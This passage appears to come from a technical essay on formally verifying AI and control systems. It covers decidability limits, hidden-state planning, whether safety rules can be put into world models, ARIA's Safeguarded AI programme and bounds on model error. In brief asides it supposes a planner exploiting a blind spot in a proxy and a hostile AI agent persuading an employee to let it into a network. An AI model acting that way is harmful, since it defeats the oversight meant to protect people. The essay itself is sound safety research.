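All the impossible cases above use programs with unlimited time and memory. Real computers are finite, and so are many models. If a deterministic program has m bits of memory, it has at most 2ᵐ states. After 2ᵐ steps it must have repeated a state, so if it hasn't opened the safe by then, it never will. The other two kinds of rule are also decidable in a finite model.

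Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, a difficulty known as the state explosion problem. A program with 64 bits of memory can have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, and stepping through them at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Merging states often helps, but Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, the number of steps needed by any checker that is always right also grows exponentially with m. The checker also needs about as much memory as the programs it checks.

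A time limit also makes a rule checkable. "Never opens the safe in the first T steps" is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see whether it opens the safe. A deadline turns "eventually answer" into "never take longer than ten seconds", which engineers often prefer.

No checker can be right about every program and always be quicker than running it. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then contradicts the verdict, opening the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and otherwise doing nothing. If the checker finishes well before the step limit, its verdict is wrong. Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The only checker that was right every time ran the program to the limit. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that ran the program for half as long and one that searched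 the code for the forbidden instruction.

This is a worst case, and small models often allow shortcuts. In the warehouse example, multiplying the table of probabilities by itself gives the probabilities for two steps. Squaring that gives four steps, and twenty squarings in all cover more than a million. The shortcut works because the table has only three rows. A model with chance or open choices can be harder to check than a single program, because running it once to the limit shows only one of its possible runs.

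Advocates of provably safe AI have a more fundamental reply, which is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. Engineers can design a system so that its safety is easy to prove, and refuse to deploy one that comes without a proof. This fully answers the halting problem, which rules out a method that works for all programs but not a proof that a particular program is safe. The braking vehicle's barrier function covers infinitely many states with no time limit, and its proof takes a few lines. The seL4 kernel is a much larger example of software that people designed alongside its proof.

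Design for verification doesn't solve the problem of size, however. Nobody chooses the weights of a large neural network one at a time with a proof in mind. Developers can train a small controller so that proofs become easier, or verify only a small component between a large network and the motors, as in the quadcopter example. (The rule must also be about something that the model can express, which is a separate difficulty.)

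Under this approach, some safe programs will fail the check. Pérez-Acle describes what the gatekeeper needs as a set A with O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where P contains all the programs that obey the rule and O contains those the gatekeeper must admit. A reliable gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some such A is decidable. If O is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper only has to recognise that form. If O is all of P and the programs are unrestricted, no decidable A exists for any of the three rules.

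The Linux operating system already works this way. Its eBPF system lets users load small extension programs into the kernel, and a verifier admits only those it can prove safe. How many safe models a gatekeeper rejects depends on how crude its check is. Pérez-Acle tested the simplest possible check, which admits a model only if it contains no forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9% of safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better check would admit more, since an exact answer is available for models this small. On all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, his more careful methods certified 98.2% for the "never" rule and made no errors.

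Rejecting some safe programs seems reasonable for a high-stakes system, because a developer can rewrite a rejected program, whereas a false pass could cause an accident. It becomes a serious problem if the checkable programs are too limited to do the job, because users will then want to bypass the gatekeeper.

### When part of the state is hidden

A designer may want to know whether any controller could keep the system safe enough, not only whether one program is safe. Algorithms can answer this if the model is finite and the controller sees the full state. Over a finite horizon, a backward recursion that picks the safest action at each step is enough.

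Often the controller sees only part of the state, as when a warehouse camera can't see a person behind a shelf. A model of this kind is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. They proved the same for avoiding bad states over an infinite horizon. The longer journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, states that these results apply when the controller has only probabilistic information about the state and the horizon is infinite or has no fixed limit.

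Asking for a rough answer doesn't help in general. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) describes a version of the result for controllers that see nothing. Even if we know in advance that either some plan succeeds at least 99% of the time or every plan succeeds at most 1% of the time, no algorithm can always tell which is true. The problem also occurs in small models. Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* constructs a model with seven states and five actions for which the threshold question is undecidable even though only the starting probabilities can vary.

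Hidden state causes this trouble because the controller has to act on its *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in. Even a model with a few states can have infinitely many beliefs. In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on 25-cell grids where it had to avoid holes but could not tell the safe cells apart. The model checker Storm explored about 18 million beliefs without finding a controller whose guaranteed chance of staying safe was above zero. Another tool, PAYNT, which tries controllers in order of memory size, took a few milliseconds to find one that needs no memory and stays safe more than half the time.

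Checking one fixed controller with finite memory is much easier. The verifier combines the model's states with the controller's memory states into a finite table of probabilities. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the check takes polynomial time in the sizes of the model and the controller. In one of their examples, a robot starts at the left of a grid four cells wide and must stay safe forever with a probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays put. A controller that always moves right fails because it leaves the grid within four steps with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A controller that moves right three times and then alternates between two safe cells passes because it reaches them with probability 0.9³, or 0.729.

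Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if any controller beats the threshold, one with finite memory does. A computer can therefore check finite-memory controllers one by one and eventually find one that beats the threshold if it exists, but if none exists, the search never ends. Fixing the horizon makes the question decidable. Chatterjee and colleagues found that it is also decidable whether some finite-memory controller satisfies the rule with probability 1, although the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

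An auditor normally receives one finished system and doesn't have to prove that no safer controller is possible. If a regulator demanded that proof, the auditor could face an undecidable problem, because no algorithm can always settle the question for a system with hidden state and no fixed horizon. Whether the finished system follows a given rule is decidable, but the check can still be far too large to carry out. For a language model that reads up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000, a table of every possible input would need about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows.

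## Can the things a safety rule is about be put into a model?

A verifier can check a rule only if the model contains whatever the rule is about. The warehouse model has three states, so a rule can only restrict when and how often the vehicle is clear of people, near a person or in a collision. Suppose the manager wants to forbid knocking someone over but tolerate brushing a sleeve. This model has one state for both, so no rule can forbid the first and allow the second. In general, if two situations correspond to the same model state, no state predicate can distinguish them.

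Some safety rules can be expressed by adding detail to the model. If its state includes positions and speeds, a rule can forbid contact above 0.2 m/s or parking across a fire exit. "Collision" is easy to model because it is a relation between positions, which sensors can measure.

"Harm" is much harder to model, because whether a bump harms someone depends on their health and on what would have happened otherwise. A vehicle that pushes a person out of the path of a falling crate has arguably helped them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a rule against causing harm could be written formally given definitions of harm and causation. Researchers have proposed both, though neither is easy to formalise in general. If the definition of harm compares what happened with what would have happened without the vehicle, the model must predict both.

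Whether a message is misinformation depends on the facts and on what its readers come to believe. A genuine photograph can inform or mislead people depending on its caption, and a chatbot's developer doesn't know what caption a user will add. A computer can store a DNA sequence exactly, as a string written in a four-letter alphabet, but whether the sequence is dangerous depends on what the molecule does inside a body, which the letters alone don't describe.

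### Rules that stand in for the real one

When the model can't represent what people care about, an auditor can check something related to it. The simplest substitute is a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that normally correlates with the real one. In the warehouse, a proxy for "nobody gets hurt" might be "the vehicle stays a metre away from everyone the cameras detect". A proxy can work well for years and then fail once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

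Suppose a route planner has 10,000 possible routes, of which 1,000 are harmful. The proxy accepts all 9,000 harmless routes and rejects 99% of the harmful ones, so it wrongly accepts ten. A planner that picks an accepted route at random will pick a harmful one about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the planner picks the fastest accepted route, and those ten harmful routes are the fastest because they cut through a spot outside the cameras' view. The planner will pick a harmful route every time, even though the proxy's accuracy hasn't changed.

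Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a rule may need to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. They also want every rule to be one that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. This helps when the system is optimizing for the rule itself, but it wouldn't help in the warehouse, where the pressure comes from the demand for speed.

Another option is to learn the predicate from data. A rule can have an ordinary logical form, such as "never reach a harmful state", while a neural network decides which states count as harmful. A proof of this rule shows that the network never labels a reachable state harmful, and the rest depends on the network's judgement. That judgement can be wrong even with unlimited data. If everyone on the warehouse floor wears a yellow vest, recordings of careful drivers fit "keep away from people" and "keep away from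 yellow vests" equally well, and a visitor without a vest is in danger under the second. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data on human preferences leave an ambiguity of this kind, and that the learned result is usually hard to interpret. (A predicate that reads the internal state of a neural world model raises further problems.)

A designer can also choose a rule that is stricter than necessary. "The vehicle stands still whenever anyone is in the room" forbids many harmless movements, but it mentions only things that the model represents. Dalrymple and colleagues give a far stricter example for advanced AI: requiring that the system have no incentive to influence the outside world. Strict rules make a system less useful, and a vehicle with no influence on the warehouse couldn't move boxes at all. They also may not prevent harm, since a stationary vehicle can still drop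 its load on someone. If "harm" isn't in the model, the verifier can prove that the system follows the strict rule, but not that following it prevents harm.

Finally, when nobody can write a rule for a component, the rule can apply to the whole system. No one has a formal definition of which camera images show a pedestrian, so "the image classifier is correct" can't be checked. A model that includes positions does make it possible to check the rule "the car does not hit a pedestrian". The model treats the classifier as a part that sometimes fails, and someone has to state how often and in what circumstances. This works well for cars because the outcome is easier to define than the component's task. It does little for a chatbot that might spread misinformation, because nobody can define that outcome.

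### What kinds of model there are

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world-state models from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each would provide if someone built it successfully.

| Level | World-state model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
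| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The rule must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is less attractive than its top rank suggests, because it requires a rule to hold in every possible world. Those include worlds in which pressing the brake speeds the vehicle up, so a rule about collisions would fail. The rules that can pass are mainly about a system's own outputs, such as the rule that the aircraft network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead.

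Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. Level 3 seems to fit these models better, because an engineer's equations of motion rest on good evidence but rarely come with a proof from the laws of physics. For surroundings too complex to describe by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the model as a readable program, which experts could then audit. They expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

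A *sound abstraction* is a simpler model that omits detail but keeps every possible behaviour. Whenever the detailed system can move from one state to another, the simple model must allow a move between the corresponding states. Every run of the detailed system then has a counterpart in the simple model. If no run of the simple model reaches a bad state, no run of the detailed system does either, provided the abstraction never maps a bad state to a good one.

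Suppose a vehicle moves forward between 0 and 1.5 metres per step, and a simple model records only which one-metre cell of the track it is in. A long step from near the front of a cell can take the vehicle two cells ahead, so the model must allow moves of zero, one or two cells. If the modeller allowed only zero or one because the vehicle usually moves 0.8 metres, some real runs would have no counterpart in the model, and a proof about the model would not establish that the vehicle is safe.

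Now put a wall at the 10-metre mark and start the vehicle somewhere between 3 and 4 metres. After three steps it has moved at most six cells in the model, which leaves it between 9 and 10 metres, so the proof succeeds. After four steps the model allows it to be past the wall, and the verifier rejects it. The real vehicle can't have reached the wall, because it started short of 4 metres and moved at most 6. A sound abstraction can therefore cause false alarms, but it can't cause a false pass. (When the model contains probabilities, a similar condition applies to distributions over states.)

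A proof of soundness always compares two mathematical descriptions. At level 4, the detailed one is physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories are accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, and the rule can also require the system to stay within those conditions. But they concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on how human cells happen to be arranged, which someone has to find out by observation.

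### People as open choices

Human behaviour is the hardest thing to put into most models. A nondeterministic model can allow for a range of behaviour without predicting what people will do, but the wider the range, the more the vehicle must be restricted. Suppose the vehicle travels at v m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², and must have stopped before anyone touches it. Braking takes v/2 seconds and v²/4 metres. A person approaching at u m/s covers another uv/2 metres in that time, so the vehicle must see the person from at least v²/4 + uv/2 metres away. If shelves limit the view to 4 metres and people walk at up to 1.6 m/s, the vehicle can travel at up to 2.7 m/s. If people may sprint at 7 m/s, the limit drops to about 1.1 m/s. If people may do anything, including stepping out from behind a shelf right in front of the vehicle, the only safe speed is zero.

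Even the zero-speed vehicle passes only because the rule ignores people who walk into it after it has stopped. No vehicle could satisfy a rule against all contact, because a person can always touch a parked one.

The same approach is almost useless for a chatbot. If the people reading its answers may do anything with them, somebody could use nearly any answer to cause harm, so only a chatbot that never answered would pass. The designer can narrow the set of behaviours, for example by assuming that nobody runs in the warehouse, but that assumption is an empirical claim about people, and a single running worker makes it false. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that one system may have strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of its interactions with society. That is reasonable, but the guarantee for a rule that depends on both can't be stronger than the weaker model allows.

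### Is a good enough model feasible?

Critics of this approach argue that proofs are about symbols, not the world. That is true, and Dalrymple and colleagues already define their guarantees relative to a model. The two sides disagree about how closely a model can match the world and whether building one is worth the effort.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that a developer who presents a proof based on a world model must still persuade others that the model matches reality. He would rather the developer spent that time on threat modelling, which means stating directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He supports using formal methods as one approach among several.

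A more specific objection is that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. To predict from first principles whether a new virus is dangerous, one would have to simulate a human body for years. A 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one stripped-down bacterial cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's initial state. When scientists at Google and Harvard mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

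The best reply is that many useful rules don't need such a model. The braking proof needs only the vehicle's speed, its distance from the wall and its deceleration, not a model of the driver's brain. The verifier can check a whole range of starting states at once, so these measurements don't have to be exact. This reply is convincing wherever engineers can bound what they don't know, but nobody knows what the bounds should be for the effect of an unfamiliar molecule on a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues call for inferring such facts from data with suitably cautious treatment of uncertainty, which states the requirement without providing a method.

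Their second reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less certain model gives a weaker guarantee. This is right in principle, and how much weaker can be calculated. But the calculation covers only the uncertainties that the modeller thought to include. It would not have helped with the package registry in the Hugging Face break-in, because the people who validated the environment saw the registry only as a channel for downloads.

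Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, its environment must be predictable, so accurate models must be possible wherever AI is most dangerous. This argument is weaker than it seems because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that no auditor can read.

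Their most general reply is that every safety strategy needs written assumptions in some form. But Hatfield-Dodds's threat modelling also puts assumptions in writing, and it takes much less effort. The formal version is worth the extra effort when the consequences of the assumptions are too complicated to work out by hand, as with the aircraft networks that turned a plane back into an intruder's path.

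Another argument against the approach is that a proof that a drone can't hurt anyone would be worth a great deal of money, so companies would already sell such proofs if they were practical. Defenders answer that proofs have been scarce because experts are scarce, and that AI will change this. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help with rules as well as proofs, for example by finding cases where two versions of a rule give different results. This answer works if only labour is missing, because AI agents can supply it. But if a proof depends on knowledge of how cells work that nobody has yet, someone still has to do the experiments, even with a faster theorem prover.

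### Two rules for a DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules from a sequence typed into a computer. Both sides of the dispute use it as an example, but often have different rules in mind.

One rule is that the machine must refuse any order that shares a stretch of, say, 50 DNA letters with a listed pathogen. The model then needs only strings of letters and the program that releases orders. The rule is exact, and a computer can check it by comparing each 50-letter stretch of the order with the listed sequences. Chance matches are not a problem because there are about 10³⁰ possible stretches of that length. False alarms would come from harmless organisms that share genes with dangerous ones, and from legitimate research on the pathogens themselves. Proving that the program never releases a forbidden order is well within the reach of current methods.

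The other rule is that the machine must refuse anything harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this version too, with a "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether the risk of a sequence being used for harm is below a cautious limit. The model would have to capture how molecular structure relates to disease. Hatfield-Dodds, who criticises a similar proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro, says it would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He adds that the function of about 40% of human RNA, a molecule that cells copy from DNA, is unknown.

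The critics are right about the general rule, but their objections don't apply to the list of known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues name synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among their easy early targets, and the word "certain" limits the guarantee to specified pathogens. This is less protection than people want, because much of the concern about AI in biology is that it could help someone design a new pathogen, which no list contains. Biologists can extend the list to similar sequences, but the machine will then refuse more legitimate orders. Biologists have to decide how far to extend it, and the proof that the program follows the list doesn't help them decide.

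Even the list depends on assumptions about the physical machine. The buyer has to know that this synthesiser runs the program in the proof and that nobody has tampered with it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. They propose building machines from simple parts, each with its own proof and a way to reveal tampering.

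### How ARIA's programme changed course

The largest practical attempt at this approach comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple directed it at first.

The original aim was a "gatekeeper", a workflow that would let a powerful AI system act only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA wanted to show that this could work in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. It planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million for the machine learning involved.

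ARIA cancelled that award in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team. The £18 million went instead to tools for writing models and rules and for checking proofs.

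Nora Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to faster AI progress than expected and a lower likelihood of timely international agreement on a gatekeeper. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, therefore turned the programme towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes. ARIA says events had falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use equally dangerous systems without one.

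ARIA chose cybersecurity partly because the need was urgent. Its call for proposals argues that AI is making software flaws much easier to find and exploit, and that defenders must secure every entry point because an attacker needs only one. Formal verification also had a record of success in this field. A programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built flight software with formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, and expert attackers could not break it, even on a manned helicopter.

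The obstacle was the amount of labor required. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) puts the work on seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI may greatly reduce this labor. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, but only 27% in another. One team used AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

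The zlib theorem states a rule that fits its model perfectly, because it relates one string of data to another. But it covers only files that the compressor produced, and a malicious file written by hand needs a separate theorem. In the letter, Ammann accepts that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and calls getting these right for a real system "genuinely hard". In the thesis, Ammann expects people to turn their attention to this work as AI takes over the search for proofs. The programme funds tools that help them find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

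ARIA changed course without conceding that the critics were right about modelling. Its stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of agreement, and according to the thesis it still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices later. But it now starts in a field where the critics' objections have least force, because a programming language already defines what each instruction does. For climate science and epidemiology, the thesis suggests that the aim may have to shift from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent, which is a much weaker property.

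Verified software also leaves the AI systems themselves unverified. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but says this can't replace work on AI safety, because anyone can turn a helpful tool into an autonomous agent by running it in a simple loop. Even if a power station's network could resist a hostile agent's attempts to break in, the agent could still persuade an employee to let it in.

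ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a further call offers £2.5–3.5 million per team, with proposals due by 31 October 2026. ARIA has not yet reported results from the eight projects. Under its terms, teams work in eight-week cycles and must state which attacks and assumptions their proofs cover, while a separate team tries to break what they build. A successful attack would show whether the fault lay in the proven code or in what surrounded it, where most of the faults lay in the distributed systems that failed despite their proofs.

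## How much can a small model error change the verdict?

Even if the model contains everything the rule mentions, its probabilities will be slightly off because they are estimates. In the model, the warehouse vehicle has a 0.90% risk of collision over 100 steps, which is within the rule's limit of 1%. This result assumes that a step from the "near" state ends in a collision with probability 0.001. If the real probability is 0.002, the risk is about 1.79%, and the vehicle breaks the rule despite the proof that it meets the limit in the model.

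An auditor would like to know in advance how much harm a model error of a given size can do, and this question has an exact answer for the worst case.

### From one step to many

The usual measure of model error is the *total variation distance* between the predicted and actual next-state probabilities. It is the largest difference between the predicted and actual probability of any set of next states. From "near", the model predicts "clear" with probability 0.999 and "collision" with 0.001, while the real values are 0.998 and 0.002, so the distance is 0.001.

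The overlap between the two predictions is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Here it is 0.998 + 0.001 = 0.999. The overlap always equals 1 minus the distance.

Let e be a number that the distance never exceeds, whatever state the vehicle is in. Suppose a run of the model and a run of the real warehouse start in the same state. Because the two sets of probabilities overlap by at least 1 − e, we can draw the two next states together so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − e, without changing either run's own probabilities. Mathematicians call this a coupling, and *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) lists it among the standard facts about total variation. If the states match, the same argument applies to the next step, so the two runs are still identical after n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ.

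A collision can happen in one run and not in the other only if the runs have separated. The probability of a collision, or of any other event within n steps, therefore differs between the model and the world by at most

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ ≤ n·e

If a rule is certain to hold in the model, it holds in the world with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. Dalrymple and colleagues give this formula in a footnote as a simple example of how a guarantee can reflect the reliability of its model. The table shows values of this lower bound.

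| Largest error per step (e) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.000001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

To keep a 99% guarantee over 100 steps, e must be at most about 0.0001. Over 10,000 steps, which take less than 17 minutes if each lasts a tenth of a second, it must be at most about 0.000001. For the warehouse rule, the risk in the model is only 0.1 percentage points below the limit, so the bound guarantees the verdict only if e is at most about 0.00001.

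Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, compare a state that never leads to failure with one that fails with probability e at every step. After n steps, their risks of failure are 0 and 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, so no smaller bound on the difference in risk holds for every model.

Bian and Abate also show that such a difference is hard to notice. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an observer sees one run of the model or one run of the world. With e = 0.001 and 100 steps, the best possible observer guesses correctly at most 54.8% of the time. So a model can be almost indistinguishable from the world over a whole run while its risk estimate is off by 9.5 percentage points.

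### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which actions to take, has a similar well-known result called the *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning* because they wanted a learner that could plan in an approximate model and still do well in the real environment. If every transition probability and payoff in the model is accurate enough, a controller's expected payoff over a given horizon is nearly the same in the model and the real environment. The allowed error shrinks with the square of the number of states and the square of the horizon. The lemma also covers safety rules, because if the payoff is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected payoff is the probability of a collision.

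The lemma's proof sets aside every run that includes a very unlikely transition, because such runs add little to the average payoff. But those may be the only runs that matter for a safety rule. The lemma is still valid, but it is useful only if the tolerated error is well below the rule's limit.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual form of the lemma overestimates how errors build up. It adds e to the misplaced probability at every step, even after the total reaches 100%. With e = 0.02 and 100 steps, this gives an error of 200%. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, as in the argument above, which gives 87% for the same numbers.

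### The same error in different places

The general bound depends on the size of the largest error but not on its location, which can matter a great deal. Each of the last three rows below describes a warehouse that differs from the model by a distance of 0.001 in one state.

| How the real warehouse differs from the model | Risk over 100 steps | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.897% | kept |
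| From "clear", people come near with probability 0.101 instead of 0.1 | 0.905% | kept |
| From "near", a collision follows with probability 0.002 instead of 0.001 | 1.79% | broken |
| From "clear", a collision follows directly with probability 0.001 instead of 0 | 9.52% | broken |

The general bound allows a risk of up to 10.4% in all three cases. The risk comes close to that limit in the last case, which could arise if people sometimes step out from behind a shelf straight into the vehicle's path. In the "near" case, the bound allows a change of 9.5 percentage points, more than ten times the actual change of 0.89.

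*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) states a finer version of the simulation lemma, for a finite horizon, that explains the differences. This version adds up the error over the states the system visits and weights each error by how much it changes the later risk. The vehicle is near a person about 8.9 times in 100 steps. Each time, the error moves 0.001 of probability from "clear", where the remaining risk is below 1%, to "collision", where it is 100%. Multiplying 8.9 by 0.001 gives 0.0089, which is the 0.89 percentage points.

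The vehicle is in the clear state about ten times as often, but an error of the same size there, moving 0.001 of probability from "clear" to "near", changes the result about 110 times less because the risk from those two states differs by only about 0.09 percentage points. Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* derives this weighting as an exact identity. Errors matter most in states from which a single step can lead to failure.

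A much larger error elsewhere can do less damage. If people approach with probability 0.12 instead of 0.1, the distance is 0.02, but the risk rises only to 1.06%. (That still breaks the rule, because the margin was so thin.)

The bound is often loose even over a few steps. Bian and Abate test it on a weather model in which humidity varies continuously. They round humidity to 1,000 levels, which causes an error of at most 0.001 per day, and calculate a 36.54% chance of two consecutive rainy days within three days. The bound allows an error of 0.3 percentage points, but the actual error is about 0.04 percentage points. One reason, according to *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025), is that these bounds assume the maximum error at every moment, even after a run has reached the event in question.

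The weighted calculation gives a much better answer, but it requires knowing where the model is wrong and how often the system goes there. An auditor who knew that the "near" row was off by 0.001 would correct it. The general bound is crude because it assumes only a known limit on the error.

### Rules with no deadline

As the horizon grows, the bound approaches 100%, and for a rule with no horizon, the verdict can actually be that far off. Suppose a step from "near" has no chance of ending in a collision in the model, but a one-in-a-billion chance in reality. The modeled vehicle runs forever without a collision, while in the real warehouse a collision is certain eventually if nothing else changes.

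*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of three states whose next-step behaviour can be arbitrarily close, but whose probabilities of ever reaching the goal are 0, ½ and 1. A proof that something never happens, however long the system runs, may therefore depend on a probability being exactly zero.

Spork and colleagues also describe a condition, from earlier work in control theory, under which the error stays manageable. The states that can never lead to a failure must be the same in the model and the world. The two risks then differ by at most e times the expected number of steps until the run either fails or becomes permanently safe, so a task that ends is easier to certify than one that goes on indefinitely. If the vehicle makes a delivery and parks for good after 40 steps on average, an e of 0.001 changes the risk by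 at most 4 percentage points.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a model by its average accuracy on recorded data. Suppose that in the real warehouse people approach with probability 0.1, and a step near a person ends in a collision with probability 0.002. A developer is choosing between two models.

| Model | People approach | Collision from near | Average distance from reality | Risk in the model |
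|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.90% |
| B | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 2.10% |

Model A is 200 times more accurate on average than Model B, but it wrongly passes the vehicle, whose real risk is 1.79% against a limit of 1%. Model B correctly rejects the vehicle. Its errors are in the clear state, which makes up ten of every eleven steps but has little effect on the risk.

The same problem occurs when people train models for control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that models that predicted the next step better did not always lead to better control. A model can be accurate overall but too inaccurate in the region a task depends on. They proposed giving more weight in training to the data that matter for the task, but for a safety rule those data may be extremely scarce.

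*Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) explains why useful data are scarce in places such as power networks and chemical plants. The relevant risk there is the probability of ever crossing a hard limit, and the most informative situations are faults and extremes that a careful operator won't try. The warehouse has the same problem. If the collision probability from "near" is 0.001, estimating it to within 0.0001 with 95% confidence would take about 380,000 recorded steps near a person, and about 380 of those would end in a collision.

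Accuracy tests also tend to check predictions one step at a time, starting each from a recorded state. Verification covers many steps, and after the first, each prediction starts from the model's previous one. Wang and colleagues note in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that errors can accumulate over these imagined runs. A model with a good one-step score can therefore still predict step 100 poorly.

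The recorded states may also differ from those the system will visit. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma in which the error is averaged over the states and actions that the controller itself produces, and an average over the training data can't replace it. Suppose the warehouse recorded human drivers who went fast only when an aisle was empty, so their logs show few collisions at high speed. A model trained on these logs may predict that speed is harmless, and a new controller that speeds past people would then pass the check. Ghosh makes the general point that a model trained by watching a system under its old controller learns that controller's habits along with the physics, and generally mispredicts actions the old controller would not have taken.

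### What "at most e per step" assumes

In the weather example, Bian and Abate could prove that e was at most 0.001 because they were comparing one mathematical model with another. When the comparison is with the real world, somebody has to estimate e, and the estimate must hold for every state the system can reach.

Kearns and Singh's learner treats a state as "known" only after trying each action there many times. It merges all other states into a single state with no reward and no exit, so it never relies on predictions about states it has rarely visited. An auditor could be equally cautious and count every unknown state as a violation, but a vehicle that often enters such states would then fail the audit.

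Covering every state also takes a lot of data. Jamieson considers the most favourable case, in which the experimenter can start from any state and try any action. Even then, the number of samples needed for a model that is accurate enough for every possible controller grows with the square of the number of states. The number needed to find one good controller grows only in proportion to the number of states. An audit of one fixed controller can need similarly few samples, as long as nobody tuned the controller on the same data. A controller tuned on those data may do well because of their chance errors. Experimenters have less freedom in a real warehouse, where they can't repeatedly place a pedestrian in front of a moving vehicle.

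The proof requires the distance to be at most e at every step, whatever has happened earlier in the run, so "wrong with probability at most e per step" should not be read as an average. A model that is perfect on 999 days and useless on the thousandth has an average error of at most 0.001, but it provides no guarantee for that last day.

Doubt about the model as a whole doesn't fit the formula either. If an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance the model omits something that would make a collision almost certain, she can't claim 99% safety, however small the measured errors are. Dividing the 5% among the steps would be a mistake, because the omission would affect all of them at once.

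### Missing variables and changed behaviour

Suppose the vehicle's camera misses people in 1% of steps, and a collision requires three misses in a row. In a model that treats the misses as independent, the probability of missing in all three of any given consecutive steps is 0.01³, or one in a million. Over 100 steps, the modeled collision risk is about 0.01%.

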